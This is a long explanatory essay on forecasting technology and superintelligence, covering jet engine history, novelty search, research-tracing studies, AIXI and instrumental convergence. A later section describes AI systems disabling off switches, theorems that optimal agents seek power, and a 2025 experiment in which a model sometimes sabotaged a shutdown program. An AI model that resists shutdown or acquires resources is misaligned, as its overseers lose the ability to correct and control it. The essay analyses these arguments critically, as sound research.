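The jet engine is a better test, because it replaced a machine that was still improving. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant argued that the jet began with what he called a presumptive anomaly, which occurs when science implies that a technology that still works well will fail under future conditions, or that a very different one would do much better. Propeller aircraft were getting faster every year in the late 1920s, and a racing seaplane passed 400 miles per hour in 1931. But engineers could already calculate that propellers would perform poorly at the speeds aircraft would soon reach.

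The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft as it circles, so its speed through the air is √(*v*² + *u*²), where *v* is the speed of the aircraft and *u* is the speed of the tip around its circle. High in the atmosphere, sound travels at about 295 metres per second. If the aircraft flies at 250 miles per hour (112 metres per second), *u* can rise to 273 metres per second before the tip reaches the speed of sound. At 500 miles per hour (224 metres per second), *u* can rise only to 192 metres per second. Near the speed of sound, drag on the blade increases sharply and the propeller wastes much of the engine's power. Researchers had measured this loss on fast-turning test propellers, so the prediction rested on experiment as well as theory.

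Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a thesis in 1928 about flying at 500 miles per hour. Great height was attractive because drag depends on the density of the air multiplied by the square of the speed. Whittle later considered an aircraft at 69,000 feet, where the air is one sixteenth as dense as at sea level. The thrust that moves it at 125 miles per hour near the ground would move it at 500 at that height.

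Whittle had a clear picture of the flight but not of the engine. His thesis considered rockets and turbines driving a propeller. He realised only in 1929 that a turbine's exhaust could push the aircraft without a propeller. Hans von Ohain reached the same idea independently in Germany. Air & Space Forces Association's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) dates the first jet flight, by a Heinkel aircraft, to 27 August 1939, and remarks that nobody who saw it had any idea of the revolution to come.

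Picturing very fast flight mattered because jets were a bad idea at ordinary speeds. In 1923, the American physicist Edgar Buckingham calculated that a jet at 250 miles per hour would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful work. This disadvantage shrinks as speed increases. Engineers who only wanted to improve existing aircraft would rightly have rejected the jet. This is strong evidence that imagining an end state can lead people to something that step-by-step improvement would miss.

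Whittle and von Ohain still relied on other people's inventions. Engineers had developed compressors to feed extra air to piston engines at high altitude, and metallurgists had made heat-resistant alloys for engine valves. The forecast about propellers was also slightly too pessimistic. The Tupolev Tu-95, a Russian bomber that first flew in 1952, exceeds 500 miles per hour with propellers, although turbines drive them.

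### Stepping stones

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue against ambitious goals, though not against modest ones such as making a car use a little less fuel. The steps needed to reach a distant goal, they say, rarely resemble it. The first electronic computers, for example, used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and the telephone. Charles Babbage, who wanted to build a computer in the 1830s, worked on gears and never finished the machine. Stanley and Lehman advise people to collect interesting stepping stones without worrying about where they lead.

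They took the idea partly from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network generated each picture by computing a shade from the coordinates of each point. Visitors chose a favourite from several variations, and the program produced new variations of it. They could also start from pictures that others had published. Stanley once started with someone else's alien face and ended with a car, because the eyes began to look like wheels.

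One of the pictures that visitors found was a convincing skull. In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley described how researchers tried to evolve that skull again by making it the target. They used the same kind of evolution, but at each step a program chose the pictures that most resembled the skull. After 30,000 generations, the results were terrible. Stanley's explanation is that the pictures that led to the original skull did not look like a skull, and people had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons. A program that was better at comparing images would therefore have done even worse.

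The experiment is limited evidence against setting goals. The researchers chose the skull because somebody had already found it. Picbreeder's visitors produced a skull, a car and a butterfly, but nobody could have requested any of these in advance. Undirected search can produce something impressive without producing the particular thing people want, such as a cure for cancer. The failure also depended on the method. Today's image generators learn to draw skulls by reducing their error on many millions of pictures, which is an explicit objective.

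### Searching for novelty

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) turns the argument into an algorithm and tests it on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using sensors that detect walls and the direction of the goal. The algorithm keeps a population of 250 such networks. It scores each one, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats, and the networks gradually grow more complex.

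In the goal-seeking version, a robot scores higher the closer it is to the goal when its time runs out. This fails if the maze has a dead end near the goal. The true path first leads away from the goal, so a robot that starts along it scores worse than one that drives into the dead end. The algorithm copies the robots in the dead end and discards the others. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which you can escape only by pushing your fingers further in.

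In novelty search, the score takes no account of the goal. It measures how far the robot's final position *x* is from places where robots have ended up before:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μ*i*), summed from *i* = 1 to *k*

Here μ*i* is the *i*th nearest earlier position, *k* is the number of neighbours the experimenter counts, and dist is the square of the distance. If *k* is 2, a robot that stops 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5, and one that stops 10 and 12 units away scores 122.

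The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive. Whenever a robot's score exceeds a threshold, the algorithm stores its final position in the archive permanently. Without the archive, robots could earn credit for returning to a part of the maze that the population had already explored and left. Recorded positions soon fill the dead end, so another robot that stops there scores almost nothing, and the algorithm favours robots that go somewhere else.

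Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose at random which robots to copy. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison on harder mazes. The table shows how many runs of each method found a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty search | Goal-seeking | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
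| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |
| Very hard (2017) | 100 | 85 | 0 | not reported |
| Extremely hard (2017) | 100 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, the goal-seeking method needed about three times as many trials. In the hard maze, aiming at the goal was no better than choosing at random. A third method, surprise search, predicts where the population is heading and rewards robots that end up somewhere else. It did best in the two hardest mazes, with 99 and 67 successes.

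### What the maze leaves out

The low score in the third row of the table is the most important for applying these results to technology. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can stop, so a search for new ones must eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep scoring well indefinitely by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The range of things researchers could try is surely much more like the open maze.

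Lehman and Stanley also used some knowledge of the goal. They defined a robot's behaviour as its final position, which made sense because they knew the task was to reach a particular place. When they used the robot's distance from the goal instead, robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as identical, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 runs out of 40. Novelty search isn't guided by the goal, but it still has to check every robot against the goal to detect success and stop.

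Other researchers have found that combining novelty-seeking with goal-seeking works better. Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez (2011) tried a task with a much larger range of possible behaviours. Seeking novelty alone had no advantage over goal-seeking there, but combining the two improved the results. Lehman and Stanley later helped to develop Go-Explore, a program that mastered *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Go-Explore stores the situations it has reached and explores from the less familiar ones, but it also uses the game's score to decide which route to each situation to keep.

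Using more goals may even make it possible to escape a dead end. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides the maze into regions and scores the robot's progress in each region separately, so a robot that does unusually well in one region can survive even if its total score is poor. The robots in the original maze may therefore have got stuck because a single number was too crude a measure of progress, not because they had a goal.

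### Tracing inventions back to their sources

Historians can check the stepping-stone argument by tracing real technologies back to the research behind them. American agencies began doing this in the 1960s because they wanted to know whether research with no intended application was worth funding.

The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight in 1965. Teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 military systems with the systems they had replaced. The 20 included the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. The teams traced what was new in each system back to "events", each a novel idea and the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports that they identified 710 events, and that 61 percent of these had a specific military system as their objective. Only about 0.3 percent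 came from undirected basic research.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. About 70 percent of the key events were research with no application in mind, 20 percent were research aimed at an application, and 10 percent were development.

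The Hindsight teams counted only work done after 1945, while TRACES went back to the 1850s and began the history of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895. The Hindsight teams also left out any knowledge that the older weapon had already used. Newton's laws didn't count, for example, because both a new missile and its predecessor depended on them. Sherwin and Isenson wrote in *Project Hindsight*, their 1967 article on the study, that the earlier systems were 10 to 20 years older. The teams found that some undirected research had taken 20 years or more to reach a weapon, so the period they counted was too short for much of it to appear.

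We can estimate how much the window mattered by applying a similar one to TRACES. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 percent of its undirected research had already happened, compared with 38 percent of the research aimed at an application. If all the development happened within those twenty years, a twenty-year window would keep 21 undirected events out of every 100 events in the full history, along with about 12 aimed at an application and 10 of development. The undirected share of events would fall from 70 percent to about half.

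That is a big drop, but half is still far above 0.3 percent, so the window can't explain the whole difference. The choice of technology must matter too, since an improved howitzer probably needs less new science than the first electron microscope. TRACES also let each team decide how to classify events, and each agency got an answer that suited it. Both studies counted the invention of the transistor as one event, the same as a minor improvement. The final Hindsight report concedes that people who only wanted a smaller amplifier and knew nothing about the theory of electrons in solids would hardly have invented the transistor.

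In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps tried to avoid hand-picked examples by asking doctors to choose the ten most important advances in treating the heart and lungs since 1945. They then traced everything people had to learn before each advance was possible. Open-heart surgery alone depended on 25 bodies of knowledge, from blood groups to anaesthesia.

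The heart-lung machine, which keeps a patient alive while the heart is stopped, shows how both views can be right. The surgeon John Gibbon knew exactly what he wanted and worked on it for nearly twenty years. But he started in 1934, the year pure heparin became available, and without an anticoagulant like it the blood would have clotted in the pump. A medical student, Jay McLean, had come across heparin in 1916 while studying substances that make blood clot.

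Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) reports the final results of Comroe and Dripps, who examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 of them essential. Of the key articles, 62 percent reported basic research and 41 percent had no clinical aim at the time, so at least 21 percent were basic research with a medical purpose. Because basic research can be directed, the 41 percent is the better guide to how often people found something useful without aiming at medicine.

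Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, complained that Comroe and Dripps did not explain how they had chosen the doctors or counted their votes. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, concluded that nobody could repeat the study as published. They instead used citations to trace advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and found that only 2 to 21 percent of the underlying research was basic. However, they classified each article by the journal it appeared in, and about 40 percent of the articles in some groups were classified as "unknown". According to Speaking of Research, which campaigns for animal research and so has an interest in the matter, Grant later called this classification too crude.

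The time window matters in medicine as well. SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, describes a later study of 29 research projects on heart disease and stroke. The study found that over 15 to 20 years, clinical research benefited society more than basic research did, while basic research was more useful to other scientists. But medical discoveries can take much longer than that to lead to a treatment. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* reports that the cancer drug ipilimumab relied mainly on 433 publications published over 46 years.

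Like the lists of simultaneous discoveries, all these studies start from successes, so they can't show how much undirected research led nowhere. They also tend to make stepping stones look more aimless than they were. *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK* includes echocardiography, which uses ultrasound to image the heart, among discoveries that bear little resemblance to the research behind them. But some of the physicists who developed ultrasound had the definite goal of detecting submarines. Most such researchers had some goal, though Stanley and Lehman are right that it was not the eventual result.

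### Goals in the history of language models

Language models have a similar history. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text to measure how predictable English is. In the 1970s, engineers at IBM used statistics about word sequences to help a computer choose between phrases that sound alike. In 2017, Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to improve translation. Researchers trained these networks on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games. General intelligence was not the immediate aim of any of this work.

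OpenAI came across part of the method almost by accident. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit in it tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although they had not trained the network to do this. The following year, Radford's group trained the first GPT model, a transformer, to predict the next word in thousands of books.

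But OpenAI's founders declared general intelligence their aim when they set it up in 2015, as DeepMind's had in 2010. Both companies pictured getting there with an agent that learned by trial and error in games and simulated worlds. DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and OpenAI's beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. These were great achievements, but the systems remained specialized, and the broad abilities came instead from models trained to predict text.

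Marcus Hutter's picture of the end state pointed him towards text. He had proposed a formal definition of ideal intelligence, and in 2006 he launched a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, and Hutter thought that doing this extremely well would require intelligence. He had identified the right task more than a decade early, but large language models did not come from the prize. The winning entries were specialised compression programs, partly because the rules limited computing power.

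The work on games also proved useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking a person, about 900 times, which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI later used a version of this technique to make ChatGPT helpful. Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on trial and error to train language models on mathematics and programming. The original plan therefore included much of the method that was eventually used, but had the steps in the wrong order.

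Language models are trained towards a single objective, lower prediction error, just as the robots in the maze were directed only towards their goal. Their success is therefore not evidence for searching without objectives. Training gets stuck far less badly than the robots did, probably in part because every word of the text provides a new score, whereas a robot gets one score at the end of its run. Researchers can measure next-word prediction easily and improve it steadily, and pursuing it happened to lead towards much more general abilities.

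### Motive, test and route

A picture of the end state can give people a reason to do the work and fund it, a way to tell whether they have succeeded, and a route to follow. Of these, the route has been the least necessary for progress. Kennedy's goal determined many of the steps, but NASA already had rockets, and the physics was settled. Whittle knew from his picture of flight at 500 miles per hour what an engine had to do, but he still had to find an engine that could do it. The AI companies knew what they wanted but had to change their initial plan.

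Trying another picture on Picbreeder was free, but some steps are too expensive for anyone to take out of curiosity. Frank Whittle let his jet engine patent lapse in 1935 because the British government wouldn't pay the £5 renewal fee and he could not easily afford it. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in the company the year before. The hope of general intelligence helped to justify spending on that scale. But a different goal can justify the spending just as well. Demand for video games, for example, funded the development of the graphics chips later used to train AI models.

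Progress has depended most consistently on a test of success, usually for the next step rather than the end state. Gibbon could see whether an animal survived on his machine, and translators could score a translation. Even novelty search needs a test to identify the robot that reaches the goal. AI has advanced rapidly without an agreed test for general intelligence because researchers could measure whether each new model predicted text or solved problems better than the last.

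A declared goal is therefore better evidence of where people will spend money than of what they will build. A forecaster who believed DeepMind's and OpenAI's stated goals in 2016 could have predicted that both would keep pursuing general intelligence for years, but would probably have expected it to come from a program that played games.

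## What can be said in advance about a superintelligence

A forecaster can look for facts that would be true of a superintelligence however people built it. Physics and mathematics provide some of these, and others follow from the fact that it would be software. Claims about how it would behave are much harder to support, because they depend on what it would be trying to do.

### Limits on any machine

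Energy is the most familiar limit. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) debated a challenger who thought a godlike AI might need more power than the Earth has available. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on 20 watts. That is good evidence that human-level intelligence can run on little power, but it doesn't show how much power anything smarter would need.

A more general limit comes from Rolf Landauer of IBM, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* × ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the machine could perform 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 7,000 times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. Nobody knows how to build such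 a machine, but the limit is clearly far above what the brain does. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never discarded any could in principle avoid it.

The speed of light constrains a fast mind more than a slow one. Light needs at least 32 milliseconds to travel from London to Tokyo. To a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person, that delay would be like waiting 32 seconds for each message. Such a machine, if spread across the planet, could not think as a single unit, though it could divide the work among parts that rarely needed to communicate.

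Experiments also take time. Suppose a ten-year medical project consists of four years of thinking and six of waiting for results. If an AI did the thinking a million times faster, the project would still take six years. The AI might choose better experiments, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues point out that simulations work only where they are precise enough, and doubt that they always will be for living organisms, economies or the weather.

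Mathematicians have proved that some problems take too long for any computer. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the time needed to play perfect chess on an *n*-by-*n* board grows exponentially with *n*. Such proofs concern perfect answers in the worst case, and chess programs easily beat every human without playing perfectly. Other limits are only assumed, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis.

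The last limit comes from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because it can't recover information that nobody measured. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, give the example of weather, which detailed simulations predict less well than local historical averages after about ten days. If errors double every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster.

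Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of human behaviour are chaotic too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. Readers replied that people cope with unpredictable things by steering them. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. This seems right, although steering requires constant contact. One reader suggested that a retreat in the countryside might free someone from a machine that had to keep correcting its influence.

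These limits rule out a machine that knows everything or can do anything. Genewein and colleagues concede that the limits can't be used to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1750. Both are consistent with the known laws of physics but may still be unachievable.

### A mathematical end point

Marcus Hutter, whose prize for compressing Wikipedia was an early bet on text prediction, defined an ideal intelligent agent in 2000 and named it AIXI. It acts in a world it knows nothing about and tries to collect as much reward as possible. At each step it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. At step *k*, with the last step being *m*, it chooses the action

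*a*ₖ = arg max{*a*ₖ} Σ{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ{*q*} 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might generate the world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. AIXI considers every program that would have produced what it has seen so far. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so it favours simple explanations. It then adds up the rewards from now until the end. The alternating maxima and sums mean it plans ahead, averaging over what might happen and assuming it will choose the best action each time.

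Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one of 100 bits and one of 103. The shorter gets 2³, or eight, times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter is correct, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. If the longer is correct, the right lever gives 10 and the left gives nothing. The expected reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 10/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever. If it gets nothing, it discards the longer program and pulls the left lever from then on. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring at least as much reward as it gives up by exploring.

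Nobody can build AIXI because its formula can't be computed. To find the programs that fit, AIXI would have to run all of them, and some never finish. Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each after a fixed time. But the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length. There are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

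Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Shane Legg, use AIXI as the upper limit of a scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter defined a system's intelligence as its average reward across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Other systems can approach AIXI's score with more computing power and better algorithms, and the scale has no natural stopping point at the human level. Genewein and colleagues also argue that predicting huge amounts of text resembles what AIXI does when it weighs programs, so current methods, with planning added, might lead to superintelligence.

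The paper calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a design for a car engine. The comparison slightly overstates AIXI's usefulness, because an engineer can compare a real engine with the maximum efficiency given by Carnot's formula, but nobody can calculate the intelligence score of a real AI system. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable programs and is not itself computable. Researchers have worked on versions that can represent themselves.

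More seriously, a program's length depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, with a badly chosen language, AIXI could start out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine would be punished forever. It would never depart from the routine, so it would never find out that it was wrong. AIXI is therefore "optimal" only on average across possible worlds, and somebody has to choose how to weight those worlds. AIXI shows that mathematics doesn't rule out minds far better than ours at learning, but we can infer very little from it about any particular one.

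### Copying, speed and shared learning

The safest positive claims about a superintelligence are about things that ordinary software already does. A company can duplicate an AI model by copying a file, whereas training another surgeon takes more than a decade. If the model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer it in 80 seconds. The copy includes everything the original has learned, and the company can pause it, store it or move it to a better computer.

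Copies of a model can also share what they learn. A thousand copies can each work on a different task, and the training program can average the resulting adjustments and apply that average to every copy. Developers already train models on many chips at once this way. People, by contrast, have to put what they know into words, and the listener then has to practise.

AI's advantages in speed and memory increase as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can read several books in seconds, and they conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $240,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

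However, copies of a model are less useful than the same number of different people when the problem is a mistaken idea. If a model overlooks a side effect of a drug, a million identical copies will probably overlook it too. Genewein and colleagues also mention an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, that slow communication benefits people because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can exchange raw data might never need to form such ideas. But models trained on human writing seem to pick up many of our concepts, so this may not be much of a handicap.

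### Reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some of what a superintelligence would try to do doesn't depend on its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it is now usually called instrumental convergence. A system that plans will look for actions that make its goal more likely to be achieved. For most goals, these include staying switched on, preventing anyone from changing the goal, and acquiring money, energy and computers.

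The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. If disabling the switch raised its chance of success from 99 percent to 99.9 percent, a robot whose only goal was to fetch the coffee would disable it. A robot that gave even modest weight to its owner's wishes might not, because the gain is so small. The argument that a system will resist being switched off is therefore much stronger for systems that pursue one goal without limit.

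The argument about the coffee robot does not assume that the robot wants to dominate anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that people who fear AI imagine an intelligent tool with an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a 2022 exchange, rightly answered that he had missed the argument.

Alex Turner and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or go down a corridor and enter one of three rooms. If we give each of the four outcomes a random score, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best plan is to stay on in three cases out of four. With 999 rooms, it would be 999 cases out of 1,000.

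The result doesn't depend on the scores being random. If a set of scores makes "off" the best outcome, swapping the scores for "off" and room A makes room A the best, and the same works for B and C. So for every goal that favours being switched off, three relabelled goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for a large class of simplified worlds. A goal usually favours keeping options open, because more of the possible outcomes can then be reached.

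The theorems are correct, but they apply to an agent that always finds the best plan for its goal, and they count all possible goals, although developers don't pick goals at random and may train a system specifically to accept being switched off. The count also depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we treat the three rooms as one outcome, "on", there is no longer a majority. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli covers many agents that plan imperfectly, but it still assumes that changing the goal would redirect the agent to whatever the new goal favours.

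Turner has warned against applying this work directly to trained models. In training, reward is a signal used to adjust the model's parameters, and the trained model need not have reward, or anything else in particular, as its goal. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in four, though he thinks research on controlling AI is going better than expected.

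Experiments on trained models have given mixed evidence about whether they resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, had models solve mathematics problems on a computer that was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown program, occasionally even when it was told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in the models they tested when the instructions clearly said that shutdown took priority, so some of it was probably confusion about which instruction mattered more.

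Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) recounts how physicists at Los Alamos, before the first atomic test in 1945, calculated whether the explosion could set the nitrogen in the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could settle this fear in advance because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has an equally good theory of how training produces goals in AI systems.

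### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky has long argued that we can predict what a smarter system will achieve without predicting what it will do. You can be almost certain that a chess champion will beat you, but you can't predict every move, because then you could play those moves yourself and would be just as good. The engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue could not have predicted its moves against Garry Kasparov in 1997, because none of them could have beaten Kasparov.

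You can even use chess ratings to work out how certain to be about a result. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than yours, the player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Like extrapolation, the formula relies on past results, and it includes nothing about openings or tactics.

The prediction relies on conditions that chess meets but much of life does not. In chess, both players start with equal forces. A grandmaster with enough time would probably beat the best chess program if the program started without its queen, so skill doesn't always make up for a lack of resources. The game also has to be complex enough for greater skill to matter. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because either player can force a draw.

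Above all, everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess. Suppose a government asks a superintelligence to make a city a better place to live. Some residents want more jobs and others want less traffic, so even if we know the machine will succeed, we don't know what the city will look like. If the government asks instead for shorter journeys to work, we can predict shorter journeys, but not whether people will like how the machine achieves them. It is clearer who has won a conflict over money or territory, so Yudkowsky's point that we can predict a win without predicting the moves is stronger there.

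We also need to know how a superintelligence would turn its intelligence into power. Bostrom compared our position to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* replies that the comparison depicts human helplessness without identifying which abilities would cause it or how they would overcome people's opposition. The objection is fair, and an answer would have to identify particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons.

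We also need to know what the machine is trying to do. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares dismiss whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win as a question of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI wants things affects what we should predict. Stockfish is an easy case, because its programmers built the aim of winning into it. With a trained model, we have to infer the aim from behaviour, and it may differ from the one the developers intended. If we don't know the aim, we can fall back on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different aims to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Predictions made this way can fail, just as a beginner who expects a chess champion to protect the queen will usually be right but will sometimes see the champion sacrifice it.

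Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, doubt that even this much prediction can make AI safe. Their main argument resembles Popper's:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons.
2. Suppose a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a very intelligent system will act safely. The system could then apply the procedure to itself.
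3. It would know the result of its own deliberation in advance, which the first step rules out. So no such procedure exists.

They offer no proof of the first step, and they concede that the argument doesn't apply to probabilities. Most people can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. The prediction that a champion will win is also only very probable, not certain, so the two arguments are compatible. A person can also predict some things about a machine without following its reasoning. For example, a computer with no connection to the outside can't send an email, whatever it decides.

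Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply to the chess example is more convincing. People often say that we don't need to predict the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because we know that each one will bring it closer to winning. They answer that this assumes we already know the program's goal. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. Outside the maze, it finds some red paint and covers the ground with it, because the goal it had learned was to have red floors. Nobody could have discovered this by watching it succeed in the maze.

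### Can intelligence be extended upward?

All this assumes that a machine can be "more intelligent" than people in some general sense. Pinker denies that this idea is clear enough to support a forecast. When the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, Pinker declined but set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker complains that people treat intelligence as an amount of power that ranges from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

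Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. In 2022, critics pointed out that models could fail to add one trophy to two. OpenAI has since used an unreleased model to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that to happen just below human level.

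Alexander also argued that abilities go together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Among AI models, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. Finally, Alexander cited a 2017 joke paper which "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, may be longer than a person but not as tall. The argument fails because a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has many dimensions.

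Pinker (2026) replied in November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In a satirical commentary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) sided with Pinker on treating intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir, and asked of Alexander's superhuman machine, "Smarter at what?"

Much of the dispute disappears once we distinguish ranking machines by capability from measuring how far apart they are. A machine that beats the best people at every task we care about is more capable than they are, however we weigh the tasks. Alexander's main claim requires only this ranking, and Pinker's objection doesn't refute it. But some forecasts also require a scale with equal units. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing of "linearly increasing intelligence" when nobody has shown that intelligence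 comes in such units. Numbering five models 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 makes progress look steady, while numbering them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps the same order but makes progress look explosive. The 80 percent figure doesn't establish which numbering is right, so nobody can calculate from test scores when a machine will be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

One of Shapira's challengers raised another possibility, that intelligence may have a limit, as the smoothness of a polished ball does, and that people may already be close to it. This is true of noughts and crosses, but it can't be true of speed, memory or the ability to make copies, where software already does far better than people. The room for improvement beyond human ability probably has to be estimated separately for each task.

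### One technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes doing this for inventions. The research group thinks it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. What it questions is the next step, in which superhuman AIs produce near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, as Cotra has suggested. Forecasters have studied how good the AIs might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult those technologies are. Epoch AI wants a few researchers to do so in three steps:

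1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take, or what resources they would need.

This approach adds explicit assumptions about AI to Drexler's exploratory engineering. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He found that the system could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year, so energy would soon stop being the main obstacle to other projects.

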